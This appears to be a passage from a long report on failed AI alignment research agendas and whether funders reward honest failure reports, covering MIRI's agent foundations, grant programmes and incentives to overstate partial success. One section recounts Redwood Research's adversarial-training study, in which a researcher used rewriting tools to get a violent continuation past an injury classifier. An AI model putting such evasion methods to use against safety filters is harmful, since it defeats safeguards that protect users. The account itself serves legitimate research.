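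Some of the people who lost confidence in agent foundations in 2020 also misread what had failed, since MIRI's statement that year covered only its 2017 research directions. MIRI's staff did not all think others should stop. One employee, explaining the leaders' view in an online discussion, wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, so that much of the field could then move to whichever worked best. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had no direction they wanted to spend their own time on. By 2024 their position had hardened, and they wanted to leave alignment to smarter people.

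It is unclear how many people read too much into the retreat, because Kosoy's "many" is her impression. One commenter on MIRI's January 2024 update similarly claimed that MIRI's "giving up" had severely demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another replied that he too had found it demoralising but would keep working, and that people should do what they think works rather than pursue something they consider hopeless to keep others trying. This is a good answer to anyone who wishes MIRI had kept quiet. Discouraging people saves them years of work if the approach really is hopeless. A more detailed account of the attempt would have let them see for themselves if it isn't.

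### Ten or twenty attempts

In a longer comment on the same update, another reader questioned how much evidence of failure there was. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to solve alignment directly with an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The commenter thought a solution within ten years was still possible.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence against an approach when the teams share an assumption that may be wrong. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and ten teams try it, each with a 10% chance of success if it is. If their chances are independent, ten failures lower the chance that the approach is sound to about 8%. Now suppose the teams share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong in a way that makes them all fail, even if the approach is sound. If the assumption is harmless, each team has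 a 20% chance of success with a sound approach, so its overall chance is still 10%. Ten failures now lower the chance that the approach is sound only to about 12%, and more failures by teams that make the same assumption can never lower it below 11%.

The commenter worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and had concluded from the failure of those concepts that further efforts were doomed. The commenter's example was the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. They spent decades looking for it because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, yet neither took the last step, even after Einstein had published it. The commenter added that, to most outsiders, this kind of work looks like somebody doing something strange in a corner until the result is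 finished. Newton's and Darwin's advances also seemed sudden.

The history of relativity shows that a field can be stuck for decades and then move quickly, but not how often this happens, because people forget the searches that found nothing. Physicists also had precise measurements that the ether theory struggled to explain, and conceptual alignment work lacks that kind of help. Still, the argument about shared assumptions holds without the analogy. It suggests that a funder can learn more from one attempt that starts from different concepts than from several more that start from MIRI's.

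### Why MIRI's failure might count for a lot

The opposite view is that others should take notice when people abandon their own idea while they can still afford to pursue it. MIRI had turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so nobody had more experience when it gave up. Its leaders had built their reputations on this research and had a strong reason to continue if they saw a way forward. According to one participant in an online discussion, MIRI also had plenty of money in reserve that it could have spent on technical research but chose not to.

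A small s does not make the approach promising either. If the most experienced group in the world had only a one in ten chance, a new group presumably has less, unless it can say what it will do differently beyond trying harder. Kosoy can, since she would use mathematics that she thinks MIRI neglected, and so can someone who starts from different concepts.

The argument resumed in 2026 under Richard Ngo's long retrospective of AI alignment (also discussed in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*). Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims at deep scientific theory. He works on it himself, so he has an interest in saying this, but he was fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety.

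Several readers were unconvinced. One had the impression that not much had come out of agent foundations. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. A third had been involved in the subject from very early on and had found the main result behind a paper on Löbian cooperation, in which programs cooperate because they can prove things about one another. He or she loved the work but saw little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building. This third remark is the most telling because the person who made it had good reason to claim more for the work.

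Ngo replied to the second reader that, before Newton, physics would also have seemed too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma. A messy subject looks the same as one that nobody yet understands. Another defender said that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying to build such a theory of intelligence, while enormously more effort had gone into deep learning. These replies explain why a sound approach might have produced little so far, but they give no positive reason to believe in this one, because an unsound approach would also have produced little.

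The two sides also disagreed about what counts as agent foundations. One participant found four lines of theory promising, though none was ready for use in AI systems: computational mechanics, singular learning theory, early work on games with many agents, and the use of causal graphs to define an agent. Ngo counted the last two as agent foundations. In a separate discussion, someone who shared Soares and Yudkowsky's verdict on the research MIRI used to fund refused to extend it to singular learning theory, computational mechanics and a few other topics. This seems the right way to use a failure report, since a reader can accept that MIRI's own lines of work were unlikely to succeed and still judge newer ones on their merits.

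An attempt at a sound approach can also fail because it comes too early. One commenter on the retrospective pointed out that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics, because scientists needed working engines to measure. Another corrected this history, noting that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, so theory and engineering had advanced together. On either account, theorists who had no capable AI systems to study may have been working too early. Their failure would then be weaker evidence against the approach, and someone who tries now, with such systems to study, might have a better chance.

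### Disappointed leaders and famous groups

People who lead a failed project may be poor judges of the whole problem. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update said he had argued with the organisation as early as 2011, when he thought it was overconfident about solving both AI and alignment quickly. He now thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

The formula shows how the first mistake can lead to the second. Soares and Yudkowsky never published figures of this kind, but suppose a leader thinks an approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and that his team would have a 90% chance of succeeding if it were. When the team fails, he should lower the 20% to about 2%. An outsider who also started at 20%, but gave the team only a 10% chance of succeeding on a sound approach, should lower it only to about 18%. The two differ only in their opinion of the team,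 so a leader who overrates his team will be too pessimistic about the problem after a failure.

This can't be the whole explanation of MIRI's pessimism. Its leaders saw how each attempt went wrong and may have learned things about the problem that an outsider would not. They also reacted to events elsewhere, such as the unexpected strength of GPT-4. One MIRI employee replied in the same comments that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares, and accepted that people should trust MIRI less on other topics if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI says.

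There is also a tension between MIRI's main complaint about agent foundations, which was that it was slow, and its wish to halt AI development. A long halt would make that complaint much weaker. After MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave, a reader asked why an organisation that wants a halt would not keep sponsoring research to do during it. The reader argued that if the halt is meant to give smarter people time to solve alignment, those people will want as much earlier work as possible.

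A famous failure can also be counted more than once. Because MIRI had founded the subject, many people repeated its verdict, and a newcomer might hear it from a friend, a blog and a grantmaker who had all got it from MIRI. If she treats these as three separate failures, each of an attempt with an even chance of success if the approach is sound, she will lower her confidence in the approach from 20% to about 3%. They are all reports of one failure, which should lower it only to about 11%. She may also be missing several other failures, by obscure researchers who quietly gave up similar work.

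### Agent foundations since 2020

Kosoy wants mathematical research on alignment to have its own organisations, conferences and academic groups. Some exist, but they are very small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists four organisations in agent foundations:

| Organisation | Founded | Full-time staff, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 (research listed as closed in 2024) | 10 |
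| CORAL | 2017 | 2 |
| Dovetail Research | 2022 | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 |

Without MIRI, that leaves eight people, out of about 600 in technical AI safety. Two of the three surviving groups started after MIRI's 2020 failure report, so the report did not stop people from founding new ones. But technical AI safety as a whole grew much faster, with the number of people rising by an estimated 21% a year, according to the same analysis. If MIRI and CORAL had twelve people between them in 2020, growth at that rate would have given agent foundations about 30 by 2025.

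These figures are rough. Their compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made what he called an intuitive guess. He also assumed each organisation had always been its present size, so the data can't show a decline within any one group. Theorists outside the four organisations are not counted under agent foundations. ARC, for example, is in a separate category for theory, with four people.

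Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field by topic and finds more activity. It lists eight researchers and ten pieces of work from the year under agent foundations. It also has separate entries for several neighbouring kinds of theory and estimates that at most ten people work on each, compared with more than 500 who adjust the behaviour of existing models in various ways. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so they will have missed some people.

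One of the eight is Abram Demski, who had no new funding when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024 but intended to return to his research anyway. In 2025 he was still publishing on tiling agents, the problem of how a system can modify itself without losing its goals. That year, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. It was to be the third in the series, and they expected about 35 people. So research on the subject continued after the loss of its main employer, partly because people like Demski kept working without one.

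It is hard to say how much MIRI's reports contributed to the field's small size. The money had gone elsewhere well before 2020. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants included $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Language models then gave newcomers something to experiment on, which would have drawn many of them away from theory even if MIRI had stayed optimistic. The 2024 closure removed more than half of the listed posts at once, but that was an employer's decision and would have had the same effect if MIRI had never explained it.

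The small number of researchers also weakens the complaint that little has come of agent foundations since. Eight people would probably not produce much in a year or two even if the approach were sound, so their thin record is weak evidence against it. MIRI's own record is stronger evidence, but its effort was also small. If MIRI kept ten people on agent foundations from 2013 until the team left in 2024, they did about 110 person-years of work, which the 600 people now in technical AI safety do in roughly ten weeks.

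## Do funders reward honest reports of failure?

A researcher who has given up on an agenda usually needs funding for her next project, so she may reasonably wonder how publishing a failure report would affect her next application. Funders prefer success, but she has already failed, so the relevant comparison is between admitting the failure and staying vague about it. If her chance of a renewal is 30% either way, her funder tolerates failure but gives her no reason to report it. If a frank report would raise her chance to 40%, the funder rewards honesty, even if a success would have raised it to 80%.

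The evidence is what funders tell applicants and what they did after particular failures. Neither is enough to tell whether a report affected a funder's decision. For example, a funder who renews a grant after a frank report might have renewed it anyway.

### What funders tell applicants

Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) shortly before it became Coefficient Giving. The call offered roughly $40 million over five months and described in detail 21 areas of technical research that Open Philanthropy wanted. Applicants first sent 300 words, and the promising ones then supplied their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. Neither the overview of the research areas nor the instructions to applicants mentioned negative results, changes of direction or final reports.

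It did use negative results to choose topics. It noted that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals, and asked for work on realistic tasks. It also wrote that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and asked for alternatives. A published failure can therefore attract money to a subject, but the money goes to whoever proposes the next thing to try, who may not be the person who reported the failure.

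Researchers leaving one conceptual agenda for another had a harder time under this call. Open Philanthropy put a dagger beside topics for which it would have "a high bar", and it encouraged applicants to choose other topics if they could. The daggered topics included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, although Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that no existing approach would be sufficient. A researcher who had reported that her agenda was hopeless, and had a new one in mind, would most naturally have applied under "moonshots".

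Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some theory. One starred topic was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, the problem on which ARC's first method did worse than importance sampling. That disappointing result evidently did not put the funder off. It helped that anyone could measure progress on this problem, which is rarely true of a conceptual moonshot.

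Open Philanthropy has written rules for students who change their plans. If a scholarship holder temporarily withdraws from a degree, it pauses the grant by default and resumes it when the student returns. Researchers who answered the AI safety call had no comparable rule for losing faith in their agenda halfway through a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists a more recent call for founders of new organisations that address catastrophic risks from AI. That may suit a researcher who wants to start afresh, but it is less useful to an established group seeking a renewal after a few bad years.

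EA Funds, the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, is more explicit about failure. Its *Transformative AI Fund* describes the money from that fund's successor as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The managers don't explain how they would treat a second application from someone whose first attempt failed, or whether having reported the failure publicly would help the applicant.

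The new fund's managers have promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, these will break grants down by cause, size and "impact assessment", and will describe a selection of grants and the reasons for making them. Donors will learn how the funded projects ended only if the managers also choose to publish that.

The people who knew that a grantee had been honest with the old fund may also have left. When EA Funds announced the closure, the fund's outgoing lead wrote that the new team did not take over the name because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Those people will still direct most of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, and the lead will advise the new fund. After that, an applicant's reputation for candour will help only if the new managers hear about it.

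The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves even more to individual judgement. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, assess the applications, discuss them and revise their views. Each funder then decides how far to defer to each Recommender, and in at least one round, according to the fund, funders could also adjust the final amounts. So an honest failure report helps an applicant if the people reading it value honesty.

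Some of the people who help funders choose projects have themselves reported a failure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six Recommenders on the main track. Five years after they reported MIRI's failure, a major funder still trusted both of them to judge other people's projects. This doesn't show that their candour earned them the role, since both led a well-known organisation and would have been plausible choices anyway.

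The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Honesty about earlier work is not one of the criteria, although an assessor could treat it as a sign of a capable team.

However, UK AISI explicitly asks for some results that another funder might regard as failures. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, it requests impossibility results, critical examination of the assumptions behind existing models of training, and evidence on when methods such as debate work and how large their remaining errors are. A proof that a method cannot work would meet this request, but an honest report that two years of work on the same method had proved nothing would not.

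AISI also runs a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants*, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers submit "milestone-based reporting", and expects progress updates against performance metrics. It leaves the details to each grant agreement and does not say publicly what happens when a researcher reports missing a milestone. A team building software can choose milestones it is likely to reach, but a researcher trying to define impact can schedule a literature review without being able to promise a definition that survives every counterexample.

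### When a small grant produces nothing

In July 2022 EA Funds approved $100,000 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, someone checking the outcomes of past grants found no sign of the game online.

A fund manager who answered questions about an undelivered project of this kind said that grantees submit progress reports every six months, which the managers use when they evaluate later applications from the same people. Grant agreements often allow the fund to take money back if progress is unsatisfactory, but the manager was nervous about doing so unless both sides had agreed beforehand what "satisfactory" meant. The manager would be much more willing to reclaim money if the grantee had spent it on something else or had not worked the promised hours. In this case, the manager believed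 that the grantee had worked the hours.

Grantees also often approached the manager themselves when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early, and asked to return the money or use it for something else. This suggests that they could admit failure to the fund privately without expecting severe consequences. It is weaker evidence about how admitting failure affected renewals. The manager called progress reports "useful inputs" to later decisions. These reports could help or hurt an applicant, and the manager didn't say which was more common after an honest account of failure.

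The manager thought the fund would not approve the same grant again under its current standards. If it did, the manager would probably want to tie payments to concrete criteria, although agreeing on them could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The original grant was made when there was plenty of money for such projects. A grantee who fails in such a period and reapplies when money is scarce may be turned down for reasons unrelated to her report.

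None of this requires a grantee to tell anybody outside the fund, and outsiders have had less information since late 2021, when EA Funds (2021) made public write-ups of its grants optional. It did so because several people had said they weren't applying for fear of having one. Applicants might, for example, worry about future jobs or want money for mental health support without everyone knowing. EA Funds said that opting out would very rarely hurt an individual's chances of funding, but might slightly hurt an established organisation's.

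These reasons are understandable, and the change probably brought in some good applicants. But one reader objected to the loss of transparency, and that loss is a drawback here. The write-ups described only what a grant was for, but they let other people ask two years later how it had turned out. People who don't know that a researcher has a grant to work on impact measures won't notice when she stops.

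### MIRI's money before and after its admission

MIRI is the best-documented case because it publicly reported its failure and published much about its finances. The table shows those finances alongside what MIRI was doing at the time.

| Period | Money | What MIRI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others | Pursuing the 2017 directions until it reported in December that they had largely failed |
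| 2021 | Received about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin | Looking for new plans |
| 2019–2023 | Spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, with no formal fundraiser after 2019 | Cutting back research, then turning to policy |
| End of 2024 | Expected to hold $16 million in reserves | Policy and communications |
| December 2025 | Raised $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, against a goal of $6 million | Policy and communications |
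| Early 2026 | Received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor | Policy and communications |

Donors made their 2020 donations to MIRI before its admission was public, since MIRI listed the donations in the same post. The dates therefore don't support the idea that the donors were rewarding the admission. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also just awarded MIRI $563,000 to support its research "going forward", a sum that the $903,000 may include. The fund's evaluators may have heard privately that the research was going badly, or they may have expected the 2017 directions to continue.

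MIRI also held no fundraiser that winter, and told donors it would make its case to them once its plans were more solid. That was considerate, since it had no new plan to offer. But it means nobody can run the most informative test, which would compare what donors gave just before the admission with what they gave in response to an appeal just after it.

After the 2021 gifts, MIRI had little need to ask for donations. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the anonymous donor together gave about $20 million, roughly three years of MIRI's spending. Cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously by that spring, so people who held a lot of it had much more to give. MIRI acknowledges in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that donors with cryptocurrency have historically given it substantial support in boom years. The boom can explain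 the timing of these gifts without reference to what MIRI had written in December.

The gifts also make it hard to interpret what institutional funders did afterwards. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it had not needed to raise more for some time because of the major support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans. If a foundation gave MIRI nothing in 2022, it might have been punishing the failure, it might have thought that a shrinking organisation with several years of reserves didn't need the money, or MIRI might not have applied.

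When MIRI appealed to donors again in 2025, it asked them to fund its efforts "to improve the conversation about superintelligence" instead of alignment research. In 2024 it had admitted that it did not know how many of the people who funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund policy and communications. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler and less technical. The 2025 result therefore measures what donors thought of a campaign against building superintelligence, at a time when far more people were worried about the technology than in 2020.

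MIRI raised $3.4 million, which was 57% of its goal but still made this its most successful fundraiser ever. About $1.3 million of the $1.8 million from individual donors arrived on or after Christmas Day. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and MIRI reports that they supplied 62% of the money. So a fair number of past supporters gave again after MIRI's admission and change of mission. MIRI counted only people who gave, however, so these figures don't show how many past supporters were driven away.

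Moskovitz's $10 million, the most striking entry in the table, is more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in the year of its failure. Open Philanthropy worked mostly for his and Cari Tuna's foundation. MIRI does not give his reasons. He may have admired its honesty about the research, but he could also have wanted to pay for the policy work regardless of what MIRI had said about research five years earlier.

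These figures show that an organisation can announce that its largest project has failed and still be rich several years later. But MIRI was famous and had loyal donors and money in reserve, so a researcher with a six-month grant and no savings can't infer much from its survival.

Soares and Yudkowsky kept their positions at MIRI after 2020, but some of the specialists left, including the agent foundations team in 2024. An organisation can keep its donors after abandoning an agenda, but a specialist in that agenda may have nothing else to offer them. If she expects to be the one who leaves, she has good reason to fear reporting failure, even if her employer would benefit from the report.

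One potential donor who commented on MIRI's 2025 appeal wanted more than an admission of failure, and asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the previous several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested that MIRI could at least give the type of project, the hours spent and whether it was still running. The commenter thought secrecy might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The statement "It largely failed" doesn't meet this request, because donors can't see from it what their money bought.

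Funders continued to support related theoretical work after MIRI gave up its own. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from ARIA, a British public agency for ambitious research, lists Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Dovetail Research and work on singular learning theory among its active projects. These projects belong to other researchers who had not given up, so supporting them does not reward a report of failure. But it should reassure anyone who worries that one group's honesty about failure will end funding for related work.

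### Why renewals alone would not settle it

Even if a funder published every renewal decision, and researchers who had admitted failure were renewed more often than those who had kept quiet, this would not be enough to show that the funder rewarded honesty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 grantees' projects all failed. Whatever they write, each of the 18 strong researchers has a 60% chance of renewal, and each of the 22 weaker ones has a 20% chance. Ten grantees publish frank reports, and eight of them are strong, perhaps because strong researchers have other offers and less to fear. On average, 5.2 of these ten are renewed, or 52%. The 30 who keep quiet include ten strong researchers and 20 weaker ones, and on average ten of them are renewed, or 33%. Frank reporting appears to raise the renewal rate by 19 percentage points, but the gap exists only because more of the frank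 grantees are strong.

The bias can also run the other way. A researcher who has already decided to leave may feel free to write a frank report because she no longer needs the funder. Jessica Taylor had stopped working on the 2016 agenda when she explained what was wrong with it, and David Matolcsi had left ARC. Neither was asking a funder to renew the work they criticised, so their cases can't show how a funder would have treated them if they had.

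Separating these explanations would require comparing researchers of similar ability whose projects failed in similar ways and who differed only in what they reported. Funders hold most of the necessary information, including rejected applications and private progress reports, but outsiders mostly see the grants that were made.

### Twenty-three grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most systematic outside look at how small grants turned out. It covers grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, Sempere searched Google and two online forums, compared what he found with the grant's purpose, and judged how well it had gone. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

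| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He described this as a success rate of 30–40%. The 11 grants that met or exceeded expectations were 48% of the 23 grants but 40% of the spending, so his figure fits the spending better. He found the rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought that a fund with so many successes was being too cautious.

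The six grants with very little information averaged about $48,000 each, more than any other group, compared with about $30,000 for the rest. Sempere first assumed that these projects had failed. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that some people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. A funder that treated silence as a sign of failure would therefore have made mistakes.

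This also reduces the pressure to report. If some silent grantees have done good work, a grantee who has done none can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. She can't be once she writes that her project failed.

Sempere's categories describe how projects turned out. He did not record which grantees had admitted failure or whether the fund paid them again, so his evaluation can't show whether honesty was rewarded. It also covers much besides research. His two published examples are Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, whose average audience had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and a community centre in Moscow. He rated the centre partly on what its organiser told him, including that it had become financially independent and that the organiser had felt somewhat burnt out.

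He told a reader that individuals pursuing a research direction had mostly done well in ways an outsider could see, and that those who had not seemed to have had less well-defined plans. He added that he might have been rating directions as less well defined because they hadn't succeeded. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports the failure of a conceptual agenda, because a funder who thought the plan reasonable when approving it may reread it after the failure and decide that it had been vague all along.

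He was more generous about changes of plan, counting a grant as a success if the grantee achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A researcher who dropped a hopeless agenda early could therefore score well by doing something useful with the remaining money, but might not if they only wrote an excellent account of why they dropped it.

Sempere kept his assessments of most individual grantees private. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He worried that a public verdict would make researchers who had produced nothing feel worse, and that others might treat them poorly, although most had probably taken a risk worth taking. He also knew that some of his judgements could be wrong. One grantee replied that he was happy for his evaluation to be published. Sempere's caution is some evidence that public failure is penalised,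 because he wanted more public evaluation and still expected people to suffer for a visible failure.

He also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. A funder that learns from this will favour applicants with a record of visible results. A researcher whose conceptual agenda failed has spent years without adding to her record, and a failure report will make up for that only if the funder counts it as a result.

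### A charity that stopped after a trial

Funders outside AI have sometimes responded well to failure, and the well-known case of No Lean Season shows what made this easier. The charity Evidence Action ran the programme in rural Bangladesh, offering poor households small loans so that one member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the harvest. Earlier trials had found that such help led more people to travel and left their families better off. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on evidence, named the programme a top charity in 2017.

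However, a large randomised trial of the expanded programme then found that households that received the offer were no more likely to send someone away to work, and their incomes did not rise. Evidence Action published the result and stopped seeking new money for the programme, and GiveWell removed it from its list of top charities. Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019, partly because of trouble with a local partner. GiveWell publicly praised how the charity had handled the disappointment and continued to recommend its deworming programme.

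GiveWell could be generous because it could check nearly everything that mattered. The trial had a comparison group and outcomes chosen in advance, so GiveWell did not have to take the charity's word that the programme had been tried properly or that it hadn't worked. GiveWell could also judge the organisation separately from the programme, because Evidence Action had other programmes with evidence of their own, and a bad result for loans in Bangladesh was not evidence of whether deworming pills worked.

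The praise also carried little risk for GiveWell. Its donors expect it to follow the evidence, so dropping a programme that had failed a trial made it look better than defending the programme would have. Even in this case, it is unclear whether candour brought in extra money, because GiveWell had recommended the deworming programme before the trial and might have kept recommending it anyway.

A funder reading MIRI's 2020 statement had none of these advantages, and Soares had left open whether the theory or the execution was at fault. If it was the execution, the failure counted against the organisation asking for the next grant. A funder could still admire his honesty, but had no way to tell whether MIRI was a good team with a bad theory or had mishandled a good one.

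In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to the trial is probably the Google DeepMind team's report on sparse autoencoders. Readers praised the report, but the team worked for a company and did not have to send it to a foundation with a request for another year's funding.

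## Why do researchers report partial success instead, and what does that do to the field?

A researcher whose agenda has stalled can usually avoid admitting failure without lying. She can write a partial-success report, in which she describes the gains she made along the way and says little about the goal she missed. Some of these reports are exaggerated, but others are fair. An example with invented numbers shows why exaggeration can be tempting.

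### A grantee's calculation

Suppose a renewal is worth $150,000 to her. She has a 60% chance of getting it if she reports partial success and a 30% chance if she reports failure. On average, a partial-success report brings her $90,000 and a failure report $45,000, so she gains $45,000 by presenting a failure as a partial success. If somebody finds out that she exaggerated, she loses $300,000, perhaps because two later grants of the same size fall through. When the chance of discovery is c, exaggerating costs her c × $300,000 on average, so it pays as long as

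c < $45,000 / $300,000 = 15%

The threshold depends heavily on how the funder treats honest reports of failure. If she had a 50% chance of renewal after reporting failure, she would gain only $15,000 by exaggerating, and a 5% chance of discovery would cancel that out. Few funders say how they treat such reports, so she has to guess her chance of renewal, and a nervous applicant will probably underestimate it.

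The calculation leaves out the researcher's conscience. Someone who would give up $50,000 rather than mislead a funder will never exaggerate for the smaller sums involved here. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone also have an unusually strong reason not to mislead each other about how to prevent it.

It also assumes that the partial-success report contains something false, which it need not. Jessica Taylor could have described her work on MIRI's 2016 agenda by saying that the group had improved its understanding of many of the problems, that she had posted several ideas about inductive ambiguity identification, and that she had worked on the logical induction paper. All of that is true, according to *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She would only have needed to omit that the ideas looked like a dead end and that the better understanding had not led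 to solutions. Because this kind of report contains no false statement to catch, c is close to zero, and even a small improvement in her odds of renewal makes it worthwhile.

### Why discovery is unlikely

Other people can catch an exaggeration if the claim is exact. The three researchers who corrected the main theorem on prover-estimator debate found an honest mistake, but the same careful reading would have exposed a dishonest one. Nobody can check "we are much less confused about environmental goals than we were a year ago" that way. To judge it, a funder would have to know how confused the group had been and whether its new understanding was any good. A theorist therefore takes a much larger risk by exaggerating what she has proved than by exaggerating what the proof is good for.

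Few people are qualified to notice when a reported partial success is really a failure. Agent foundations is such a small field that a funder looking for an expert reviewer will often find one of the author's collaborators or competitors.

The original goal can also become hard to establish. One critic of the field's record discussed a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things because nobody told them not to. The critic predicted that if a robot cleaned a room well, broke nothing and let people switch it off, many alignment researchers would say this had never been the hard part. Another participant cited a comment from the time arguing that solving the problem for housecleaning robots would not obviously help with superintelligence. The critic read that comment differently, and even with the texts in front of them, the two could not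 agree on what researchers had been trying to achieve only a few years earlier. A funder who approved a loosely worded plan will have the same trouble when its author later describes the goal to fit the results.

### What researchers say about the pressure

Nobody who worked on a conceptual agenda seems to have publicly admitted exaggerating to win a grant. The available testimony is about milder things.

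Taylor wrote that "the official story" was "somewhat misleading" because she mostly did other work while officially leading the 2016 agenda. She did not say that anyone had meant to mislead, and she did not mention funding in this context. But an outsider who saw the paper's list of eight problems would have assumed that Taylor, its first author, was working on them. A funder who later judged the agenda by its slow progress would have overestimated how much work had gone into it.

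Vanessa Kosoy said she had mostly kept her criticisms of MIRI to herself because she had been on its payroll. MIRI had never pressured her to stay silent, and she did not blame it, but she said it "still feels unnerving to criticize the people who write your paycheck". A funder can therefore discourage candour without ever punishing it or wanting to. Kosoy was talking about criticising an employer, not about reporting the failure of her own work, but the two are hard to separate when the employer invented the agenda.

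Pressure can also keep researchers working on projects they have come to doubt. A researcher who joined the field in late 2017 recalled continuing some projects after the worry behind them had come to seem less important, partly from a habit of finishing things and partly because they had a PhD thesis to write.

Several people described the effect of short grants in the comments on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). One thought that almost all junior researchers had an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This commenter had stopped and was much happier, but would have stopped sooner without short-term grants, "where needing to visibly make progress is important". Another had repeatedly spent months working alone and unfunded on the hardest version of the alignment problem, and had burned out each time. A third, who was involved in running MATS,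 a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, wanted some of those researchers to have one or two years of unconditional funding without six-month deadlines. The post they were responding to blamed incentives, so people who felt the pressure were probably more likely to comment.

The clearest admission comes from an experimental project by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a May 2022 post, Redwood described training a classifier to reject any story continuation in which somebody is injured. It used adversarial training, in which people and software looked for continuations that fooled the classifier. The post reported that this made the classifier more robust against unaided people, people using a special rewriting tool, and automatic paraphrasing.

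In September 2022 Redwood wrote that the tone of this post had been "too positive", and that it regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". It added a notice saying so at the top of the post. Redwood had hoped to build a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. The finished classifier still failed on randomly chosen story continuations, and adversarial training had not lowered the rate of those failures. Using the rewriting tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood also suspected that much of the improvement it had measured came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the attackers' examples. It did not claim to have shown that the method fails, because its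 own training choices might explain the result.

Redwood did not explain why it had been too positive at first, so the episode doesn't show that money was the cause. A reader who later reviewed the second post praised Redwood for not insisting on its first account, and believed that it had made no similar error since. But that account was hard to maintain because a person with the right tools could find a glaring failure in less than an hour. Nobody can refute the claim that a definition is promising in this way.

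### When partial success is sincere

It is equally plausible that many researchers who report partial success believe what they write. Failed agendas do leave useful things behind. Taylor thought the 2016 agenda conveyed a valuable style of thinking about alignment, although it proved difficult to develop. Barnes and Christiano's trouble with debate gave later theorists a precise obstacle to work on. Redwood's tools made its contractors twice as fast at finding weak examples that fooled the classifier, and Redwood reported this in the same post where it admitted missing its main target. Researchers who mention such gains are not hiding anything, and doing so makes their reports more useful.

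Conceptual researchers can also learn a great deal without getting visibly closer to a solution. One of them, who works on aligning AI systems that would learn the way the brain does, compared his 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. To keep his spirits up, he kept a list of what he had learned since the year before, and it grew quite long. By the end of the year he had two general plans for solving the problem, but he thought both had severe flaws that might be impossible to fix, and he had no better ideas. He wrote that he was still in the mud, but in a noticeably different part of it. One funder could read this account as failure and another could read it as progress.

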